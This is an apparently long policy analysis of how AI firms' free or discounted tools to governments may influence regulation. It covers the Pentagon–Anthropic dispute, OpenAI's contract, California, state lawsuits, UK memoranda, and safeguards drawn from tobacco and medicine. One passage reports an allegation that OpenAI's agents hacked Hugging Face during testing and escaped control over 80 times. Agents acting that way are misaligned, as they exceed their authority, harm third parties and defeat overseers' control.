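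Officials and suppliers insist that the change went well. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Sankar, speaking as Palantir's technology chief, said the switch had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had an interest in saying so. Still, seven months is quick for replacing software in so many classified systems, and much less than the 18 months the British government expects to need to replace Palantir in the health service.

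The difference probably comes from what each government was replacing. The Pentagon changed the model inside Maven but kept the system, and Palantir kept its place in it after the dispute. The NHS has to replace the platform that connects its data. If this is typical, a company that supplies only the model is easier to remove than one that supplies the system around it.

### OpenAI's contract

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The published terms allowed "any lawful use" and referred to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

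After protests from users and staff, Altman announced amendments on 2 March that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Tillipman says the word "intentionally" could leave room for surveillance as a by-product of another task. She also thinks the main difference from Anthropic's approach is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted to enforce its own prohibitions, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the government interprets. If the government later reads the law more loosely, OpenAI can object, but probably only afterwards.

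OpenAI also runs the models on its own cloud, where it says it can monitor their use and block requests that cross its limits. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that this could restrict the military more in practice than Anthropic's written terms would have. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's safeguards would be allowed to keep blocking a lawful request. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped good models would persuade the government to put up with safeguards that annoy it. He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

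The Pentagon thus accepted from OpenAI something fairly close to what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. The public record fits two explanations. One is that officials cared mostly about the principle that a supplier must not overrule them. The other is that they had just lost their only supplier for classified work and needed a replacement quickly, which would have improved OpenAI's bargaining position.

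### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

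The other case, under a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military's need for AI therefore worked against Anthropic in court, because it made the judges less willing to interfere with the military's choice of supplier.

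On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law even if it has no bad intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using old versions indefinitely. He also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

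Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The government's best argument is about accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, says that a company may decline military work but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, but a weaker one for calling the company a security threat, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

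On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude at the discount Anthropic renewed through OneGov, but the Pentagon will not buy it.

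### Who depended on whom

In February 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic about as heavily as a customer can. Michael said it had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon still expelled the company, although the simple version of the inequality predicts that it would have put up with Anthropic's terms.

Part of the explanation is that the Pentagon limited the disruption of losing Claude. It kept Claude running during the war, signed a replacement the same day, and already had agreements with three other labs. Being indispensable also gives a supplier little power if it won't or can't withdraw. Anthropic gave up its main source of leverage by promising not to leave troops without the tool, and the government had reportedly planned to keep the tool by force if necessary.

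Dependence also raised H. Hegseth complained that Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation, which would have mattered little if the military had been using it only to write memos. A government may tolerate a great deal from a supplier it relies on, but its reliance becomes a threat if the supplier claims a say over how the government acts. Overcharging the Pentagon, or breaking a safety rule it didn't care about, would not have had this effect.

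Likewise, the company will resist a demand only if complying would harm it more than losing the business. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Hegseth's order threatened its sales to every military contractor, and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars. The company could bear such a loss. In November it completed what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. A smaller firm that relied on defence work might well have given in. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes other US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

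A partnership can therefore give the state power over a company, especially when several rivals could do the job. But the government used that power to try to remove limits on its own use of AI, which would not help a regulator that wanted stricter ones. Anthropic lost its place because it refused a demand, so the dispute is little evidence of whether OpenAI, Google or xAI could expect leniency in return for accepting one. A better test would come if a civilian agency brought a serious case against one of those companies and the Pentagon were asked how much it would mind losing the supplier.

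## What happened to AI rules where firms gave tools

Several governments that accepted tools from AI companies have since made important decisions about those companies. The table lists five of these decisions, each with the gift or discount that came before it.

| Government | Gift or discount | Later decision | Days between | Result for the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | ChatGPT for $1, 6 August 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws, 11 December 2025 | 127 | Favourable |
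| US federal | Claude for $1, 12 August 2025 | Export-control order against Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | 304 | Unfavourable |
| California | Free training and tools, 7 August 2025 | SB 53, an AI safety law, 29 September 2025 | 53 | New duties, but lighter than in an earlier bill |
| US states | Half-price ChatGPT, 10 September 2026 | Eight lawsuits against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | 34 | Unfavourable |
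| United Kingdom | Anthropic memorandum, 14 February 2025 | Reported further delay to an AI bill, 7 June 2025 | 113 | Favourable |

Two of the decisions clearly suited the giver. In both cases, the government was already moving in that direction before it received the gift.

### Washington

The federal campaign against state AI laws began before the one-dollar deals. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and GSA announced the ChatGPT offer five weeks later. In December President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and hold the country back in its competition with China.

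Some donors wanted this. Meta, OpenAI and Google had warned against state AI laws, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). But Anthropic's Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban in June 2025, two months before the company matched OpenAI's one-dollar price. The order also helped companies that had given the government nothing.

In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI itself proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the government access to their models and knowledge in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This was the kind of access a testing body needs, not the one-dollar chatbot, which OpenAI didn't offer until August. The submission is good evidence that OpenAI wanted this bargain but weak evidence that the government agreed to it,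 since the White House received more than 10,000 submissions and Trump's order did not make relief depend on supplying access.

By the summer of 2026, the same administration was restricting the companies that had given it tools. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls these arrangements a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims one.

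The administration also began requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to get its approval for the organisations that could use their restricted security models, according to a CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously made this decision themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

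Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same one-dollar offer, yet one received an order and the other a request, so the offer can't explain the difference. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had already led to the supply-chain designation, is a more likely reason. Officials may also have thought one company's models were more dangerous than the other's. The discounts could still have softened the government's treatment of both companies, but any goodwill Anthropic gained from them wasn't enough to keep its best models on sale. No public document connects the restrictions with the discounts.

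### California

On 7 August 2025, at Google's San Francisco office, Governor Gavin Newsom announced agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft. The companies would provide AI training and software to schools and colleges serving more than two million students, at no cost to the state. Newsom said the agreements were meant to prepare Californians for jobs that use AI (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom partners with world's leading tech companies*, 2025).

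Echelman (2025) pointed out in *Free AI training comes to California colleges* that the companies stood to gain millions of new users. An adviser to the community colleges told him that the tools would save "hundreds of millions of dollars" but could not give an exact figure. Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, doubted that anyone yet knew how to teach "AI literacy".

Most of the gift was for students and teachers, who don't write AI laws. But Google's agreement also covered training for state employees, and its security executives could brief the governor's office on cyber threats. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) was non-binding, involved no payment and let any party leave with 30 days' notice. Its commitments were "not conditioned upon reciprocal actions by a Party". This rules out an explicit bargain within the memorandum, but the state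 could reciprocate without one, and a careful lawyer would probably have included the clause whether or not anyone expected a favor in return.

Newsom signed SB 53 less than eight weeks later. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who reveal serious risks and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Newsom said the law balanced public safety with the growth of the industry (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

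SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The earlier bill would have required outside audits and made developers liable for some harms. But most of the weakening came before the August gifts. Newsom announced a working group on AI when he vetoed SB 1047, and in June 2025 it recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Those recommendations became the core of the new law.

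One important change did come after the gifts. In early September 2025 legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53, TechCrunch reported. Technology companies had fought such audits elsewhere. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later thanked the governor's administration for helping to refine it, so the office that had accepted the gifts helped shape the text. But the industry had objected to audits since SB 1047, when most of the free training didn't yet exist, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

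Reports conflict on whether Meta and OpenAI opposed the final bill. Government Technology described them as among its largest and most vocal opponents, but *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited a Politico report that neither had publicly opposed it. Trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, did oppose it. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse it, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Of the August donors, Adobe and IBM probably had little at stake, because the main duties fall on developers of the largest models.

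OpenAI again proposed linking voluntary access to regulation when it wrote to Newsom on 12 August 2025, suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had joined the EU's code of practice. Companies' voluntary cooperation with testers would then have replaced a state law. California accepted only a narrow version, under which the state may let developers follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards "harmonization with the federal government".

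Conclusions about the gifts' effect also depend on which gift is paired with which decision. Newsom signed an agreement with the chip company Nvidia for free AI training in August 2024, and vetoed SB 1047 the next month. In August 2025 he accepted more free training, and in September he signed SB 53, a safety law. In October he vetoed two other AI bills, one on employers' use of AI in decisions such as firing and the other on children's use of chatbots, objecting that both were too broad. A critic of the gifts could cite the vetoes as evidence, and a defender could cite SB 53.

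In June 2026 California made a deal with Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates much more directly. State and local agencies could buy Claude at half price, with free training and advice from Anthropic's developers. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) listed SB 53 as part of the state's approach to AI when it announced the deal. It presented the law and the discount as compatible and did not suggest that one was in return for the other.

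The California Department of Technology made Anthropic's Claude the first AI assistant available to every state agency through its purchasing portal. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the department must also recommend updates to SB 53, a state AI law, including changes to the definitions that decide which developers it covers. A recommendation that spared Anthropic new duties would deserve a close look, but it could have a good technical reason. The definitions partly depend on how much computing power a developer uses, and that threshold will go out of date.

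### The states that sued OpenAI

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI extended its new federal discount to all state, local and tribal governments. It said the offer would make public services faster and help governments defend their computer systems. Thirty-four days later, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company.

Eight U.S. states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designing it to win users' trust by being overly agreeable. They also alleged that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions and encourage people to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some want limits on self-improving AI. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections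 for young users, and said it would work with states on industry-wide policies.

The discount didn't prevent the lawsuits, but that is weak evidence about whether gifts work. A coordinated case in eight courts takes months to prepare, so the attorneys general had probably begun before OpenAI made its offer. Voters in all eight states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whose departments buy most of the software. Politics may have mattered too. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and a similar consumer-protection strategy had won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

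OpenAI has advertised the use of ChatGPT by agencies in Georgia, North Carolina and Minnesota, and none of these states is among the ten that sued it in 2026, which are the eight, Florida and California. That might look like a sign that customers go easier on the company. But if the ten had been a random selection from the 50 states, the chance of missing all three would have been

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) ≈ 0.50.

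The pattern is therefore about as informative as a coin toss.

California sued OpenAI before reaching its agreement with the company. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit because OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and withheld information from investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

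Eighteen days later OpenAI announced a discount for California's state and local agencies. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same terms that OpenAI had offered every state in September. OpenAI therefore didn't give California better terms to make peace, or withhold the discount because the state had sued. The state was willing to buy from a company it was suing. A settlement on unusually generous terms would be more suspicious than the timing of the deal, especially if records showed that departments using ChatGPT had pressed for the settlement.

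### The British memoranda

The British case comes closest to a gift taking the place of a rule. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. Such a law would have required the companies to give the institute that tests frontier models the access they were already giving it.

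Ministers had reportedly meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. They signed the memorandum with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, and ten days later the Guardian reported that they had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. On 7 June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. Google agreed in July to help train up to 100,000 civil servants, and OpenAI signed its own memorandum on 21 July. The government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

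Newspapers had already reported delays to the bill when Google and OpenAI signed their agreements, so the agreements can't have caused those delays, although talks with the companies must have begun before they signed. Anthropic's memorandum came before both reports, but the bill was already late. The government gave better public services and economic growth as its reasons for the partnerships. It also worried that regulation would drive AI companies away. A wish to attract these companies could explain both the memoranda and the delay without either causing the other.

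The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI aren't legally binding, and neither company promised its help in exchange for a delay. Still, voluntary access may have made the bill seem less urgent. Minutes would be strong evidence of this if officials cited the companies' cooperation as a reason to wait, and evidence against it if they cited only Washington and copyright.

### Lobbying and campaign money

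AI companies also try to influence rules more directly, by lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that lobbying on AI across all companies reached a record $130 million in 2025.

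Lobbying disclosures leave out most of the employees who work on a company's political strategy. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that corporate policy teams are "very roughly" 13 times as large as lobbying teams. Their averages suggest a smaller gap, with about 52 policy staff and 18 lobbyists per Fortune 100 company. Even by those averages, lobbyists are only about a quarter of the two groups combined. Hall and Sun can't tell how much of their time policy staff spend on politics.

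Campaign money is larger still. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donation is an exception, though supporters of light regulation have raised far more.

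GSA's estimate of $1.4 billion in savings from the AI deals is many times larger than any of these sums, but the deals probably cost the companies much less than that. Lobbyists and political funds also deal directly with lawmakers, while most free chatbots go to people who don't make laws. Lobbying and campaign spending grew in the same period as the gifts, so a lenient rule in 2026 could easily result from the spending, the gifts, or both.

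### Why the dates cannot settle it

Gifts and light rules can be correlated even when the gifts have no effect on the rules. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 60 are friendly to AI companies and 40 are wary. Friendly governments write light rules 80% of the time and wary ones 30% of the time, whether or not they receive tools. Companies give tools to 50 of the friendly governments and 10 of the wary ones.

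Of the 60 governments that receive gifts, 43 (72%) then write light rules, compared with 17 of the 40 (43%) that receive none. The difference of 29 percentage points comes entirely from which governments the companies chose. Selection can also hide a real effect. If companies gave mainly to governments that were about to regulate them, the gifts could make the rules lighter and still appear useless, because the recipients' rules would remain stricter than everyone else's.

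Comparing one company with another is also difficult, because rivals offered their tools at about the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all offered federal agencies tools for a dollar or less, and Microsoft provided its Copilot assistant free for a year, according to *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026). If the government became more lenient towards all five, there would be few major American developers left to compare them with.

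The hardest effect to detect is a rule that nobody proposes, because an official who decides that a safety requirement isn't worth a quarrel with a useful supplier may never write the idea down. Britain at least announced a bill, so people can see that it is missing. Researchers could look for abandoned drafts, or for subjects that disappeared from an agency's plans after it adopted a tool, but agencies drop ideas for many reasons and often keep such papers confidential.

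### A study that could do better

A better study would compare similar public bodies that adopted a tool at different times. Counting lawsuits by states is the obvious place to start, but there are too few states. Ten of the 50, or 20%, sued OpenAI in 2026. Suppose that using ChatGPT halves a state's chance of suing, from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

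n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² = 196

states in each group, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that level of certainty. Even if using ChatGPT prevented every lawsuit, a comparison of 25 states with 25 others would often miss the effect.

Smaller decisions are more useful because officials make so many of them. Consumer-protection offices, for example, receive complaints about many companies and choose which to investigate. Suppose that some offices adopt ChatGPT but no rival product. Before adoption, they investigate 30% of complaints about OpenAI and 30% of those about its rivals. Afterwards, they investigate 24% and 32%. The estimated effect of adoption is

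(24 − 30) − (32 − 30) = −8 percentage points.

The rivals' figures show how the offices' general strictness changed, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. To detect an effect of this size, researchers would need about

n = 7.84 × 4 × (0.3 × 0.7) / 0.08² ≈ 1,030

complaints in each of the four groups, or more than 4,100 in total. That is a lot. The Federal Trade Commission had received only about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT by August 2025, according to WIRED. Researchers would have to combine many offices and several years.

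They would also need offices that had not adopted ChatGPT. Otherwise, if OpenAI improved its product and complaints about it became less serious everywhere, that could look like favouritism. Making the same comparison in those offices and subtracting the result would solve this problem, but it would take about four times as many complaints, roughly 16,500, and more if cases within an office tended to have similar outcomes.

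The records would have to include when each office began using the tool, how many of its staff used it, who handled each complaint and what the office paid. If offices that paid full price became just as lenient as those that paid a dollar, familiarity or dependence would explain the leniency better than gratitude.

The study would still fail if offices that liked OpenAI adopted ChatGPT first. Researchers could look for start dates that were unrelated to an office's opinion of the company, such as those set by when an old software contract expired. It would be better if a state that couldn't train all its offices at once chose their order by lottery. This would cost almost nothing, and every office would still get the tool. But the state would have to stop offices from starting early and stretch the rollout long enough for complaints to accumulate.

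Researchers could also compare the changes companies request with those the government makes, much as *Hall of Mirrors* compared donors' comments with agencies' discussions of their rules. GSA's AI clause would suit this because both drafts and the final version are public. A researcher could list every change the commenters requested and check whether GSA adopted donors' requests more often than other companies'.

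Suppose the comments contained 600 requests, 40 of them from donors, and GSA accepted 30% of the others. GSA would have to accept about 51% of the donors' requests for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many companies would ask for the same change, so fewer than 600 of the requests would be independent. Donors may also employ better lawyers, so the researcher would need to compare donors with companies of similar size that gave nothing. The clause governs what agencies buy, so even a clear result would not show whether gifts affect safety rules.

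## Rules that separate receiving gifts from regulating the giver

A government can guard against a gift's influence without measuring it first, just as courts keep judges away from their relatives' cases without waiting for proof of bias. It can refuse a company's gift, disclose it, have a neutral party vet it, or keep it away from the officials who regulate the company. It can also pay for oversight itself, so that nobody needs the gift. Several of these rules have been tried in tobacco control and medicine, with mixed results.

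### Bans in tobacco control

The strictest rules on gifts from an industry come from the World Health Organization's tobacco-control treaty, in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires countries to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, and in 2008 the treaty's members adopted detailed guidelines for doing so. Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013), no official should accept payments, gifts or services from a tobacco company, "monetary or in-kind". No part of the public sector should accept contributions either, even for schools or community projects. The only exceptions are payments that a company owes under a settlement, a law or a binding agreement.

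Under the guidelines, governments should also reject partnerships, non-binding agreements and any voluntary code that the industry offers in place of enforceable rules. A similar rule for AI would have barred Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the voluntary testing agreements. It would also cover free software. The Philippine Department of Health, for example, defines a contribution as anything given, in money or in kind.

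In theory, such a ban prevents goodwill towards the donor, dependence on free supplies and donations that replace rules, but few countries have adopted much of it. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that governments had implemented 16% of them. Of the countries that had implemented any, 83% had implemented less than a third. The researchers relied heavily on governments' own patchy reports, so actual implementation may be somewhat higher. By 2025, 102 countries reported at least one measure, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of 17 Indian states.

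The new measures typically applied only to health ministries. A tobacco company that cannot give to the health ministry can still approach the finance ministry, which cares about tax revenue. A ban on gifts from AI companies that covered only the testing body would have the same gap, because companies could still give to the department that sets the testing body's budget.

It is hard to tell whether the bans lead to stronger regulation. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries using a 0-to-100 index of industry interference. Countries that scored 10 points higher on interference scored about 0.9 points lower on a tobacco-control scale from 6 to 29. Another table in the study gives a difference of about 0.55 points, which could be due to chance. Countries with fewer safeguards against interference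 had weaker tobacco control overall.

The part of the index closest to gifts, which covers the industry's donations and charitable projects, had no clear link with the overall score. It was associated with weaker health warnings on packets, but Lee and colleagues tested 56 such pairings, and about three would look significant by chance alone. Governments that already want weak tobacco rules may also be more willing to take the industry's money.

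### Hospital limits on sales visits

American hospitals provide better evidence, because researchers could compare doctors' prescriptions before and after a rule changed. Between 2006 and 2012, some teaching hospitals restricted visits from drug companies' sales staff. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors who were not subject to such rules. It used 16.1 million prescriptions in eight classes of drugs to measure how each drug's share of its class changed in the two groups.

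Before the rules, drugs that sales staff promoted had an average share of 19.3%. The rules were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or almost 9% of that share. The average share of unpromoted drugs rose by 0.84 points from 14.2%.

Eleven of the 19 hospitals restricted gifts, limited sales staff's access to the building and set up a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these, but at only one of the other eight hospitals, which each lacked at least one of the measures. If the type of policy made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, the hospitals chose their own rules, and those that adopted all three measures may have been more determined to change prescribing in other ways too.

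According to Larkin in Relias Media's *Does detailing change prescribing behavior?*, no centre banned sales visits completely, and the most common restriction was on meals and other gifts. Doctors could still hear from companies about their drugs. This suggests that a regulator could refuse a company's gifts and still get most of its information, although the study can't separate the effect of fewer gifts from that of fewer visits.

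People also have to know the rules that bind them. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's policy on conflicts of interest.

### Disclosure

Publicly disclosing a gift lets outsiders look for favouritism and may embarrass the giver or the recipient into stopping. It does not make an agency less dependent on the donated tool.

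The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 required US drug companies to report their payments to doctors. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, examined meals and travel paid for by four large companies. Massachusetts and Minnesota already had disclosure laws, so the federal law should have changed less there than in neighbouring states. The number of doctors who received meals fell by nearly 890 a year more in the average neighbouring state than in Massachusetts or Minnesota. Spending on meals also fell, but the drop was statistically clear only around Minnesota. Travel payments did not change significantly in the main analysis. These estimates are fragile because each comparison used only 16 observations. Officials put the cost of compliance at $180 million a year.

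Fewer free meals do not necessarily change what clinicians prescribe. In 2021 the Sunshine Act began to cover payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, compared 440,136 of these prescribers with doctors, for whom the rules had not changed. The newly covered group's share of generic prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', or about one prescription in 435, which they call "likely clinically insignificant". Generics already made up about 85% of the newly covered group's prescriptions before the change, which left limited room for an increase.

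The UCLA Anderson Review reported that a study of the Massachusetts law by Chao and Larkin found some physicians were "immune to disclosure" and concluded that it might take a ban to eliminate such conflicts of interest completely.

Disclosure can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When this was disclosed, the guessers discounted the advice too little, and the advisers exaggerated more, partly because they felt that the warning made exaggeration fair.

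Disclosure does harm when it makes the advice worse by more than the listener's added caution corrects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser with a secret conflict overstates the value by $3 and the listener takes off $1, leaving an error of $2. If disclosure leads the adviser to overstate by $6 and the listener to take off $3, the error grows to $3.

Later experiments disagree about how common this is. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms prevent the worst effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's deliberate lying is unrealistically obvious. A tester who softens one sentence about a helpful company is much less obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and still warn that mandatory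 disclosure can make the problem worse. They add that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but most governments have only one official AI tester.

Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence. One cited US laws on lobbying and foreign agents as rules that work because the government enforces them strictly.

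There is still a good case for a public register of AI gifts. It would be cheap, because governments receive far fewer AI gifts than doctors receive free meals. It would also give researchers the date, value and terms of each gift. The register might have to omit details of a security model, but it could almost always name the donor.

### Screening by someone who doesn't want the gift

Staff who could use a gift are poorly placed to judge whether to accept it. The World Health Organization addresses this problem through its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016. The framework bars any dealings with tobacco and arms companies. If another company offers a gift, a specialised unit investigates the donor and assesses the risks before the organisation accepts. The UN system's due-diligence framework also excludes partnerships with the tobacco industry,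 according to GGTC (2025), a tobacco-control centre.

Two of WHO's conditions on company contributions would be useful for AI. The contributions may not pay for setting norms and standards, and they may not become so large a share of a programme's funding that it depends on them to continue. Under the first, a parks service could accept a one-dollar chatbot, but a body writing AI safety standards could not accept a developer's credits for that work. The second would make an agency consider what it would do if the donor left.

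Screening blocks the most dangerous gifts and lets the others through, so the recipient gives up fewer gifts than under a ban. It takes longer than accepting every gift, and there is little evidence on how often it changes a decision. How well it works also depends on how independent the screeners are. At WHO, the Director-General makes the final decision and also has to raise money for the organisation.

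### Firewalls and recusal

A government can keep the gift if it sets up a firewall between the office that negotiates for and manages the tool and the officials who regulate its maker. The regulators take no part in the deal and have no contact with the maker's sales staff, and the purchasing office may not discuss enforcement with them. The regulators don't develop goodwill toward the company because they never deal with it as a benefactor. The ban on discussing enforcement also prevents the manager of a popular tool from asking a colleague to be lenient with the supplier.

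The rule should block requests for leniency but still allow warnings about the product, because employees who use a chatbot every day will notice faults that a regulator ought to know about.

The US government did something similar for offshore oil. The Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from oil companies and regulated the safety of their rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that some of the service's staff had accepted gifts from the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the department split the service into bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. All three still answered to the Interior Secretary, who could weigh safety against revenue much as the old service had.

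AI policy has the same weakness. As Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle signed the memoranda with AI companies and was also responsible for the bill that would have regulated them. Dividing the work between separate teams of civil servants could not have separated those two jobs, because he held both. In the United States, the president is in charge of GSA's discounts, the testing centre and export controls.

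A firewall is therefore more useful for small decisions than for big ones. A complaint about a chatbot may never reach a minister, so separating the offices can protect the official who decides whether to investigate it. A major safety law always reaches the top of government, so protecting that kind of decision would require an overseer that answers to someone else. GAO is one model, since it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. But GAO audits and advises, and an agency that could impose fines would find it harder to stay outside a president's control.

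Recusal removes a person from a decision instead of separating offices. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but an agency's one-dollar licence doesn't make any official richer, so it creates no duty to step aside. A better rule would cover the official who negotiated the deal or took credit for its savings, and staff on loan from the company. This would cause little disruption in a large department, but in a small testing body it could remove the only person who understands the model.

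These rules also work only if someone recognises the conflict. An academic told Wei and colleagues that government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices often don't know how AI companies work.

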